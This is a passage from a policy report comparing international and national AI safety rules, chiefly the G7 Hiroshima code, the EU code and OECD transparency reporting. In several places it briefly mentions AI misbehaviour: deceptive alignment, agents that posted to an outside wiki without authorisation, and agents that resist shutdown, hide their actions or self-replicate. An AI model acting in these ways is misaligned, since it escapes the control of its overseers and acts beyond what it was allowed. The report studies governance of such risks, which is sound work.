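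California's law would require the developer to publish a report before release and follow its own framework, so whether it may release the model depends mostly on what it has already promised. The developer would also have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. The test result alone would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU incident rules that found no duty to report near misses.

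In California, the company could be fined up to $1 million per violation if it broke its framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. In Europe, a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Californian fine would do little to deter a company that expected to earn billions from a model, though the publicity from being fined might deter it.

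None of the five texts requires a government to approve the release, and in every case the developer is the first to judge its own test. The texts differ mainly in what happens if the developer judges badly. Under the Hiroshima code, outsiders might learn only that the company had tested for biological risks and considered the result satisfactory. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office would receive the evidence and could reach a different conclusion.

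The EU rules may also protect people outside Europe, though Schwab and colleagues report that analysts disagree about this. Some expect companies to apply the EU code's safeguards everywhere because they are built into the model. Others expect companies to prepare full documentation for Europe and much less for everyone else. Both could be true. A filter that blocks questions about viruses would be easy to keep in every country, but a company might send the detailed test results only to Brussels.

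### Whether Hiroshima came first

The Hiroshima code was the earliest of the five texts, but it preceded the Bletchley Declaration by only two days. Britain had been preparing its summit for months, so the declaration can hardly have been a response to the code. Most of the code's wording on severe risk came from the White House commitments of July 2023. The G7 can reasonably claim to have produced an early list of severe risks that several governments had agreed on, but not to have started the discussion.

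### Whether later rules drew on it

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the law, lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. It begins with a phrase about misuse and control from the Bletchley Declaration, then gives all seven of the Hiroshima code's risks in the same order. It also repeats the G7's slip "design acquisition". The White House text has neither that slip nor the item on chain reactions, so the EU almost certainly worked from the G7 version.

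The EU code relies on this passage in turn. Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The code's safety chapter cites both Article 56 and Recital 110 as a basis for its list of four main risks. Neither the two provisions nor the list mentions Hiroshima, so a reader would have to compare the texts to notice the connection.

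The additions that the G7 made to the American list under Japan's chairmanship also have counterparts in the EU code:

- **Nuclear weapons** are part of the CBRN risk.
- **Attacks on critical infrastructure** are part of the cyber risk, and developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days.
- **Models that create other models** come under loss of control.
- **Chain reactions** are no longer a separate risk, but the chapter lists them among the features that can make a risk systemic.

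This supports the view that Japan helped, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. The EU had helped write the G7 text and was already negotiating the AI Act. Without Hiroshima, it could have found most of the same risks listed in the White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 list was probably useful because the EU had just agreed to it. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after the G7 issued the code.

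The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the Hiroshima code existed, so CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* overstates the link when it describes the Act itself as "inspired by" the Hiroshima code. The parts of the EU code that would matter most to our developer, such as the tiers, the duty to stop and the reports to a regulator, have no equivalent in the Hiroshima code. The tiers and the duty to stop are much closer to the Seoul commitments.

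At the Seoul summit, governments and companies treated the Hiroshima code differently. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including Japan, wrote that they would keep supporting the code's "operationalisation" and acknowledged the Friends Group. This shows political support, but the leaders did not use the code to write new rules.

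The companies' commitments do not mention Hiroshima. The eight items in their summary of good practice match the eight White House commitments. On research, the companies kept the narrower American wording about "societal risks", so they seem to have gone back to the American text and ignored the G7's revision.

California's SB 53 was an attempt to turn a state expert group's recommendations into law, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Governor Newsom convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, and its report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "international standards" into their frameworks, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. A company could mention the Hiroshima code there, but it would not have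 to.

Few governments elsewhere had firm rules that could have drawn on the code. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The G7 had offered its code as a stopgap until governments had fuller rules. Nearly three years later, most of these governments had addressed the risks in writing but still did not require developers to test for them.

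### Whether it delayed something stronger

Those figures do not by themselves show that the Hiroshima code encouraged governments to settle for voluntary rules, because many governments preferred such rules for their own reasons, including a wish to attract AI companies. Better evidence would be a company arguing that it needed no further rules because it already followed a code endorsed by the G7 leaders, or a government accepting that argument.

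None of the four later texts contains that argument. This is weak evidence against the claim that Hiroshima delayed stronger rules, which remains untested, because companies are much more likely to argue against regulation in consultation responses and private meetings than in the rules governments publish.

The EU is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the code displaced stronger rules, since it adopted binding rules and used the code in writing them. The code could have done the most harm in the United States, because most frontier developers are based there. But Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international agreements cannot bind the US federal government, which treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. If Leicht is right, there was no stronger international agreement covering the American companies for the code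 to displace.

A milder claim is more plausible, that work on the Hiroshima code may have taken time officials might otherwise have spent agreeing on thresholds. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders promised continued support for the code, which has no thresholds, but only "note" the companies' commitments, which do. In a statement the next day, however, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit. They named help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as possible severe risks. Japan joined that statement too, so its support for the Hiroshima code did not stop it from endorsing the more demanding work on thresholds.

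## What companies have reported under the Hiroshima code

The G7 monitors the Hiroshima code only through the OECD's reporting framework, a public questionnaire. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon completed it in 2025, but Meta and xAI never have. Some of the reports describe tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act on their own. The companies volunteered this information, since none of the 2025 questions mentioned these dangers. The OECD does not verify the answers, and they are weak evidence that the code changed what companies do.

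### Who may report and what the OECD checks

According to Bogen and colleagues, an organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) or another place that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek probably cannot report.

The framework sets almost no technical requirement for the organisations that report under it. It is meant for "advanced AI systems", but Bogen and colleagues note that the OECD defines these as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition includes spam filters. The reporting organisations have included a South Korean preparatory school and a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees.

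The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains the procedure:

1. The organisation answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
2. The OECD's staff check that it is based in an eligible place, that no answer is missing and that the links work.
3. The OECD publishes the full report and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the Hiroshima brand.
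4. The organisation reports again within 12 months. In the meantime the OECD may ask for an extra report, or for supporting information that it will not publish.

The OECD states that its staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a company falsely claimed to have tested whether a model would help with nerve agents, the staff would check that the link beside the claim worked, but not whether the claim was true.

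The OECD may remove an organisation from the list on four grounds:

- It turns out to be based in an ineligible place.
- It has not reported for more than a year.
- It misses the deadline for an extra report.
- It has acted inconsistently with its report, or has given information that it did not believe to be accurate.

Only the last ground concerns what a company does about risk. The OECD does not investigate, so a company would lose its place on the web page on this ground only if the OECD learned of the problem from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

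Even the yearly deadline has been applied loosely. Organisations that reported in April 2025 were due to report again by April 2026, but the OECD published no new reports from them until 2 October, probably because of the switch to version 2.0 in May. By late November, nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had still not published a second report, though their first reports remained on the OECD's public list.

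### Who has reported

Sources give different totals for the first round because organisations kept joining during the year:

- **19** had reported by 23 April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced this group.
- **20** had reported after TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, joined on 28 May. The OECD analysed these reports.
- **24** had reported by 18 November, after Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA. Bogen and colleagues studied this group.
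- **25** had reported by the end of the year, after the Indian company Infosys joined on 29 December.

The OECD now mistakenly describes its 2025 analysis as covering 25 reports, but only 20 existed when it published the analysis in September.

Under version 2.0, the OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November. The largest developers took part unevenly:

| Developer | First round, 2025 | Version 2.0, to 19 November 2026 |
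|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Amazon | Yes, in October | No, though it pledged to |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No |

Meta, xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they were willing to make voluntary promises about frontier risk, but they may have seen little benefit in a second set of documents. Without their reports, a reader cannot use the framework to compare all the leading Western developers.

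More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0 when it opened in May 2026, according to the OECD, but fewer than half of them had reported by 19 November. Anthropic reported although it was not listed as having pledged.

Japan no longer has the most reporting organisations. In the first round it had nine of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues counted, against seven from the United States and none from France. Under version 2.0, France has ten of the 35, Japan eight and the United States seven. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so the number of reports from a country may depend heavily on how strongly its government encourages local firms to take part. The organisers of the University of Tokyo workshop based their claim that Japan leads the world in disclosure partly on participation. That claim was reasonable for the first round but is now out of date.

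### What the 2025 questionnaire left out

Version 1 had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and AI's benefits to society. Most questions were open, with no limit on the length of answers.

None of the 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mentioned help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, or self-replication, three dangers on the code's list. The first section covered the code's action on testing, but it began by asking how an organisation classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks". Another question asked how the organisation works with others on "systemic risks", a term the code does not define.

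The questions on security followed the code much more closely. For instance, the OECD asked how companies protect unreleased model weights and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. Since the questionnaire covered these details, a wish to keep it general does not fully explain why it left out the list of dangers.

Leaving out the list made it easier for a company to complete the questionnaire without discussing catastrophic risk. This supports the claim that the G7's attention to severe risk weakened after 2023, but it is poor evidence against Japan in particular. The G7 commissioned the questionnaire under Italy's presidency, and the OECD acknowledges on its web page *G7 reporting framework* that "leading AI developers" informed the OECD's work on it. Open questions also had an advantage, because a company with a lot to disclose could write as much as it liked.

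### How four frontier developers answered

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google each published a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. Three of the four described their tests for dangerous capabilities in some detail.

| Company | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Self-replication | Rule for dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests for chemical and biological risks | Tests for cybersecurity risks | Tests for "model autonomy", a broader category | Safeguards before release or further development, depending on the level |
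| Microsoft | Tracks all four kinds of weapon | Tracks destructive attacks, including on infrastructure | Tracks "advanced autonomy", a broader category | Pause if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Google | Not among the examples in its answer on testing | Tests for offensive abilities | Tests for "self-proliferation" | Extra measures at set capability levels |
| Anthropic | Only through links | Only through links | Only through links | Only through links |

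OpenAI reported that a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before any further development. It also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and the research groups METR and Apollo. Its answer on systemic risks began with protecting children and elections and mentioned its research on measuring CBRN risks only afterwards, but OpenAI had not been given a definition of systemic risk.

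Microsoft made the clearest promise to stop. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. The Hiroshima code contains no such rule. Microsoft also acknowledged the limits of its evidence, writing that many widely used tests predict real-world behaviour poorly.

Of the three, only Google came close to naming self-replication directly. It also described "deceptive alignment", a danger the G7 left out of the code, in which a model appears to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing other aims. Google had set capability levels at which it might use automated monitoring for deceptive behaviour. In its answers on testing, it gave offensive cyber abilities, child safety and persuasion as other examples, but not weapons. Its capability levels for severe misuse might still cover weapons.

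Anthropic's report was only ten pages long, less than half the length of the Romanian firm's, which Bogen and colleagues list at 22 pages. Almost every answer directed the reader to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a separate website. The report itself did not mention weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or self-replication. The hub did give substantial information, including capability thresholds for CBRN weapons. But the company can change the hub at any time, so someone who follows the links a year later may not find the policies that applied in April 2025.

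According to OpenAI's report, the company tests its models for biological risks, and a worrying result should trigger safeguards. The report doesn't include the results, so readers who want to know whether the latest model could help a novice prepare a dangerous virus have to look elsewhere, such as in the documents OpenAI publishes with each model. Anthropic's report also leaves out this result, but it indicates where to start looking.

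### Japanese companies' reports

The nine Japanese reports in the first round were 10 to 18 pages long, compared with 28 pages for Google's, 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's. Most of the Japanese reports came from telecommunications operators, such as NTT and KDDI, or IT services companies, such as Fujitsu and NEC.

Bogen and colleagues found that firms of these kinds wrote methodical reports and treated AI as part of their existing risk management. The firms described ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews, but showed "limited engagement with AI-specific challenges, such as frontier model risks". This judgement covers the whole group, which also includes the Canadian operator TELUS, so individual Japanese firms may have discussed those risks more fully.

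The omission is mostly reasonable, because none of the nine makes frontier models. A telephone company that uses AI to answer customers' questions does not need a laboratory trial to test whether the system helps people work with viruses. Still, the omission limits what Japan's high participation shows. Japanese firms made up over a third of the first round but probably added little to public knowledge of how companies manage catastrophic risk. Most of that knowledge came from four or five American companies.

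### What the first round showed

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) presents its findings as "preliminary insights". According to the OECD's announcement, many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including red-teaming and using AI tools to study how models behave. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices.

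These findings describe what companies wrote about themselves. The 20 reporting organisations also differ widely, including both OpenAI and the school, so general statements about the group do not show how well the few frontier developers were managing severe risks.

Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about specific models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). About a third relied heavily on links.

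Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so an organisation could confirm that it had a policy without explaining what the policy required. Most answers did not clearly separate existing practices from plans or trials. Few included figures, such as error rates, that would help a reader judge whether a safeguard worked.

Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the staff to give more, because they can refer readers to documents they have already published. These companies may not be hiding anything, since repeating a long safety policy in another format takes time and may introduce mistakes. But a set of links defeats one of the framework's main purposes, letting people compare companies.

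Some of the remedies Bogen and colleagues propose would matter for severe risk. Companies would explain how they rank risks, whether their safety teams are independent of product teams, and who decides in high-risk cases. They would also disclose which parts of their reports an outsider had audited. If red-teamers found that a model gave useful help with a nerve agent, the company's answers would show who could delay its release and whether that person was also responsible for meeting the launch date.

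Seventeen organisations served on the task force that helped develop the framework, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half had submitted a report.

### Version 2.0

The OECD addressed several of these problems in version 2.0, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It replaced open questions with more structured ones and gave model developers, application developers and deployers different sets of questions. A company that only uses another firm's model no longer has to explain how it selects training data.

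The new version is aimed mainly at organisations "beyond large model developers", as the OECD puts it, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms. Its new participants include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. These organisations may have useful things to report about privacy or reliability, but they have little to contribute on biological weapons. Large American developers, including Google and OpenAI, made up five of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round and four of the 35 under version 2.0.

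But version 2.0 also contains questions that are more relevant to frontier risk than anything in version 1. In the title of a June 2026 article for the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Ségerie and Salter called version 2.0 good news for transparency. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites them as saying that the OECD now asks explicitly about AI agents, and about systemic risks with indicative thresholds. Another question invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

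The indicative thresholds could give companies a rough common level for systemic risk, making them less likely to interpret the term in completely different ways. They may help a developer decide what to report, but they are not capability thresholds in the sense of the Seoul commitments, because reaching one does not oblige the developer to add safeguards or withhold a model.

The questions on agents are similarly promising because developers could use them to report on loss of control, which the code does not name as a risk. For example, a developer could explain how it tests whether an agent resists being switched off. But a firm with a simple agent for booking meetings could answer in full without mentioning control.

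Because the OECD separates questions by role, it can reach out to small firms without weakening the framework on frontier risk. It could ask a great deal of model developers and keep the form short for everyone else. Whether it does so may depend partly on the companies. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed to an informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. Microsoft knows which questions it can answer usefully, but it also has an interest in avoiding questions that would embarrass it.

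### Reporting without naming a risk

Saeri and colleagues consider version 2.0 an improvement but identify a serious gap. The OECD does not ask organisations which AI risks they face or which safeguard is meant to address which risk, so a company can describe its risk management without naming any risks.

For example, a developer could truthfully report that a senior committee reviews every model, that red-teamers test each one before release and that filters block harmful answers. A reader would not learn that the committee worried mainly about help with making viruses, or that the filters were built to stop hate speech. Some of the multiple-choice answers refer to particular areas of risk, so a developer can be open if it wants to, but a less open one can complete the same form without giving such details.

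Other corporate documents suggest that many companies would leave out the gravest risks if they could. Saeri and colleagues examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32% of the top 100 did not acknowledge any AI risk. In the same group, 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, which the researchers counted as one category. But only 4% acknowledged that AI systems might themselves acquire dangerous capabilities, and only 2% that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

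Companies that develop general-purpose AI also acknowledged familiar risks more often, with 85% citing discrimination but only 15% citing conflicting goals. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when Saeri and colleagues drew it up, and both write about such dangers more than most companies do. A company that omits a risk from its annual report has also not necessarily ignored it. Still, the pattern is a good reason to ask companies about severe risks by name.

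Saeri and colleagues argue that companies can name a risk without helping attackers, because they can acknowledge a danger without revealing how well prepared they are. They want confidential reports to regulators to supplement public ones, but note that in most places only frontier developers have a channel for reporting AI risks this way. They propose that all large companies report on a small common set of risks, plus others that depend on the company's industry and role in AI. The OECD could take most of a frontier developer's list from the Hiroshima code.

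### Whether reporting changed what companies do

Participants told the OECD that preparing a report had helped them internally, according to *Reporting Framework*, a web page by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry presents this as evidence of the framework's value. Bogen and colleagues write that preparing a report can, for example, clarify who is responsible for what, reveal gaps and bring scattered policies together. These benefits are plausible, since a company that has to write down who can halt a release may discover that nobody has that authority. But organisations that volunteered for a scheme are likely to speak well of it, and better coordination does not necessarily mean that a company has added tests or safeguards.

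In their answers, the four frontier developers mostly described policies they had already adopted. Anthropic first published its policy on capability thresholds in September 2023, a month before the G7 issued the code. Its hub lists that policy under the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and a business pledge also made in Seoul. Microsoft wrote in its report that the various frameworks it deals with overlap significantly. Hersey found that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

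When several codes and laws contain much the same provisions, a company's report cannot show which of them affected what the company did. This is consistent with the Hiroshima process having had little effect of its own, but doesn't prove it. An additional code might still help a safety team win approval for an expensive test, because the team can point to three promises instead of one.

Climate reporting offers a more hopeful comparison. Saeri and colleagues cite research on listed companies in Britain, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to similar European firms after the law required them to publish those emissions. Outsiders could compare the published figures from year to year. But reports under the Hiroshima code are voluntary, and there is no standard unit, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, for measuring the risk that a model helps a terrorist.

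Voluntary reports are also a poor way to find out about failures. In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. In 2025 the Hiroshima questionnaire had asked companies whether they publicly report information about incidents, but an answer about general policy would not have revealed a case like this.

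Still, outsiders can hold a company to what it has published. If Microsoft released a model despite a risk it could not reduce, critics could quote its promise to pause, and the OECD would have grounds to remove Microsoft from the list. Repeated reports could be more useful, because researchers can look for tests and safeguards that appear only in the second one. Sixteen organisations, counting Google, have now reported twice, but the change of format will make their reports difficult to compare, because a ticked box in 2026 may describe the same practice as a paragraph in 2025. Comparison will be easier from 2027 if the OECD keeps the questions the same and the frontier developers keep answering them.

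## Japan's turn to AI promotion and its effect on the Hiroshima process

In 2025 Japan passed a law meant to get more AI built and used, and that December its cabinet adopted a plan to make Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. Neither text mentions AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. A revised plan, adopted in July 2026, has much more on frontier AI, nearly all of it about cyberattacks. Japan's promotion of AI at home probably shaped the work of the Friends Group, which Japan runs. It is much less likely to have changed what the G7 agreed, because other members were moving toward AI promotion at the same time or earlier.

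### The AI Promotion Act

Under Article 1, the AI Promotion Act's purpose is to promote the research, development and use of AI in order to improve citizens' lives and the economy, according to the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025). Article 3 adds the aims of keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan and making Japanese AI industries more competitive.

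Most of the duties in the Act are duties to take part in AI:

- **The national government** must draw up a basic plan for AI and use AI in its own offices.
- **Universities and research institutes** should try to develop AI, spread their results and train experts.
- **Companies** should try to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI. They must also cooperate with the government's measures.
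- **Citizens** should try to learn about AI and cooperate too.

The Act contains no duty to test a model before releasing it or to report a serious incident. It also has no separate category for frontier developers, so a company training one of the world's most capable models has the same duties as a small business that uses a chatbot.

The main passage on risk, one paragraph of Article 3, warns that AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways might facilitate crime, leak personal information, infringe copyright or otherwise harm citizens' "peaceful daily lives". It calls for transparency and other necessary measures in response. "Crime" is broad enough to cover a terrorist who uses a model to make nerve gas, but the other examples suggest that the drafters had more ordinary harms in mind.

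The law sets no penalties. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then gives companies guidance and advice. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government may also publish the name of a company that violates its obligations.

Article 17 of the Act commits the government to help write international norms, and Article 13 requires it to issue guidelines that follow the general purpose of those norms. The Act does not name the Hiroshima process, but the Hiroshima code is an obvious candidate for a norm the guidelines should follow. A firmer code would therefore have given Japanese officials a reason to write firmer guidelines. The code has no capability thresholds, so it gives them no reason to introduce any.

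In February 2024, Japan's ruling party outlined stronger rules, including binding duties for developers of powerful models, but the Act has no equivalent. This difference is the best evidence that promoting AI weakened Japan's own approach to frontier risk. However, a party outline carries much less weight than a government bill, and the Act does not present the Hiroshima code as a reason for omitting binding duties.

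### What Japan could do about a dangerous model

Suppose an American developer wants to offer a model in Japan, and tests suggest that it gives novices real help in preparing a dangerous virus. Under the Act, the government could:

1. collect information about the model and study the danger;
2. ask the developer to cooperate, for example by sharing its test results;
3. advise it to add safeguards or delay the release;
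4. name the company publicly if it refused.

The Act would not let the government order a test, impose a fine or keep the model off the market. Other Japanese laws would apply if someone used the model to commit a crime, but by then the harm might already have happened.

Advice and publicity may work better in Japan than this suggests. KeAi Publishing's release *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* describes a review in its journal *Risk Sciences* by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. According to the review, Japanese agencies have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, ministries work closely with organised business, and companies care about compliance and their reputation, so voluntary guidelines can constrain what companies do.

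But these conditions fit a Japanese telephone company much better than a frontier developer in San Francisco. The developer might still follow the advice in order to protect its business in Japan, especially if it hoped for government contracts. It would be less likely to if the advice meant delaying a release worldwide.

Wang and Yokoyama also explain why Japan chose promotion. The population is ageing, many industries are short of workers, and the engineers who maintain companies' old computer systems are close to retirement. Japanese people also use AI less than people in other advanced economies and trust it less. In surveys by the researchers' team in several countries, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but were the least confident in their understanding. Yokoyama concludes that the urgency came from "the economic and social cost of AI going unused".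 These reasons are domestic and have little to do with the G7.

### The first Basic Plan

The cabinet adopted its first plan under the Act on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) says Japan lags behind even some smaller economies in AI investment and calls for a "strategic offensive". The government would use AI in its own work, support AI for robots and factories, and encourage people of all ages to try AI.

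The plan sorts risks into three kinds: technical, social and national security. Technical risks include mistakes and invented answers. Social risks include bias, crime, disinformation, privacy violations and excessive dependence on AI. Cyberattacks are the only example of a national security risk. The plan presents managing risks largely as a way to relieve public anxiety so that people will be willing to try AI. This is sensible for risks that people worry about, such as deepfakes, but it gives less reason to address dangers that most users never think about, such as AI helping to cause a pandemic.

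Only two of the plan's 63 numbered measures deal mainly with severe misuse or the testing of powerful models. One directs the police to respond to crimes such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud, and the other strengthens Japan's AI Safety Institute.

### The revision of July 2026

The plan was due for review about once a year, but the government published a draft revision after six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* relayed a Jiji Press report that officials had written the draft with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) again linked the change to the launch of Claude Mythos, which the plan itself does not name.

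Promoting AI remains the government's main aim. It still wants Japan to be the most AI-friendly country, and most of the 80 numbered measures in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) concern adoption, industry, data or skills. But five now deal mainly with severe misuse or frontier AI, and they are much more specific than the two such measures in the first plan.

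The new plan warns that AI agents might find a system's weaknesses, plan an attack, carry it out and revise it by themselves. In response, the government will:

- use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own critical systems;
- warn operators of critical infrastructure and software companies to strengthen their defences;
- have the AI Safety Institute assess how capable new models are in cybersecurity;
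- work more closely with foreign governments and AI developers.

Much of this comes under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, which starts with fields such as finance. In November 2026, after a wave of attacks, the government announced a further emergency package (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026).

The plan mentions weapons once, in a measure on responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks, fraud and "various forms of terrorism including CBRNE terrorism" (the E stands for explosives). The National Police Agency is in charge of the measure, and the only example given of what it should do is improve its handling of cyber incidents. This would do little to establish whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous bacterium. The AI Safety Institute might find out under a separate instruction to evaluate frontier AI for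 threats to national security, but the plan does not specify which threats.

The plan does not mention loss of control by name. Its closest provisions call for "control functions" in the design of AI models and for technical safeguards such as guardrails. A footnote also describes three ways for people to stay responsible when AI does the work, from taking part in each task to supervising the whole process. These ideas would help an office decide who is responsible for an agent's mistake, but they do not address an agent that hides what it is doing or copies itself to avoid being switched off.

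The plan lists "AI creating AI" among recent advances, while the Hiroshima code treats models that train other models as a risk. The cabinet meant AI-written software, which is not quite the same as models training other models, but it did not mention that such work might become harder for people to supervise.

| Severe risk | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
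|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Not named | Not named | Named once, as a form of terrorism |
| Cyberattacks with AI's help | Not named, apart from crime in general | Named | Named, with detailed measures |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Not named | Not named | Operators should strengthen their defences |
| Chain reactions | Not named | Not named | Large failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
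| Self-replication or training other models | Not named | Not named | Not named as a risk |
| Loss of control | Not named | Not named | Not named, but calls for control functions |

Sanae Takaichi, who brought the principle of human control to the G7 in 2016, was prime minister when the cabinet adopted both plans, so unfamiliarity with the principle is unlikely to explain its absence from them. Officials may have considered loss of control too remote a danger for a plan they revise every year, or may have left it to technical guides. They were also responding to an AI model whose most obvious danger was hacking.

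The July plan is still good evidence that promotion did not simply push severe risk aside. The government wanted more AI, but it added measures on frontier AI within seven months, once it had a concrete reason. It also promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act because of the risks from such models. CSIS had suggested that the government could use companies' Hiroshima reports when it investigates advanced models, but the plan does not provide for this.

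### What Japan promoted abroad

When Prime Minister Kishida launched the Friends Group in May 2024, he pledged to take the lead in formulating global rules on the appropriate use of generative AI, as Nordot (2024) reported. Japan described the group's work differently in February 2026, when Takaichi announced in a video message to the AI summit in India that Tokyo would host a ministerial meeting on the "utilization" of AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). The ministerial meeting was the Friends Group's second meeting in person.

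In *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, her message to the delegates, Takaichi (2026) said that she had made AI a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explained after the meeting that Japan had wanted it to bring in more developing countries and spread AI industries around the world. Cambodia's minister, for example, spoke about his country's experience with adopting and governing AI, according to Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026).

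The meeting produced an action plan for the coming year with five voluntary initiatives (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Three concern governance: workshops on the OECD principles and the reporting framework, training and information-sharing, and studies of how different countries' rules fit together. The other two concern using AI, through sharing examples of successful projects and building skills and infrastructure. None of the five is specifically about severe risk.

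An annex describes what 20 governments, companies and other organisations will do. Sorting them by their main subject takes some judgement, but the overall pattern is clear:

| Main subject | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk from frontier AI | 1 | SaferAI's workshop on large-scale risks to society |
| Severe risk in part | 1 | Anthropic's safety tests and its policy on capability thresholds, alongside data on AI adoption |
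| General governance and transparency | 9 | Adobe's seminar on labelling content; NTT's advice on managing AI in a large group |
| Governance mixed with adoption or skills | 4 | Microsoft's governance advice and training courses |
| Adoption, skills or investment | 5 | The Japanese aid agency JICA's online courses for developing countries |

SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned one workshop on modelling frontier AI risks, while the United Nations Development Programme described an effort to raise $10 billion and help create 40 million jobs by 2035. The annex does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The four Japanese organisations with their own entries (Fujitsu, JICA, KDDI and NTT) offered nothing specifically on severe risk.

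The count alone is not a fair measure of Japan's priorities, because participants offered their own projects and several described work they were already doing. A country short of computers and engineers has good reason to ask for those first. Some of the general projects could also spread the code's warnings. Japan and Singapore, for instance, plan to compare the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries. An official in Hanoi or Manila might first learn about self-replicating models from that comparison.

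Still, Japan had more influence here than it did in the G7. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications helps lead work under all five initiatives and could have added a sixth on dangerous AI abilities. It might have had other priorities, because the first Basic Plan combines outreach through the Friends Group with support for Japanese companies that want to sell AI infrastructure in developing countries. A ministry official promoting Japanese data centres to a foreign government would have little reason to start by discussing whether AI could help someone make nerve agents.

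### The AI Safety Institute

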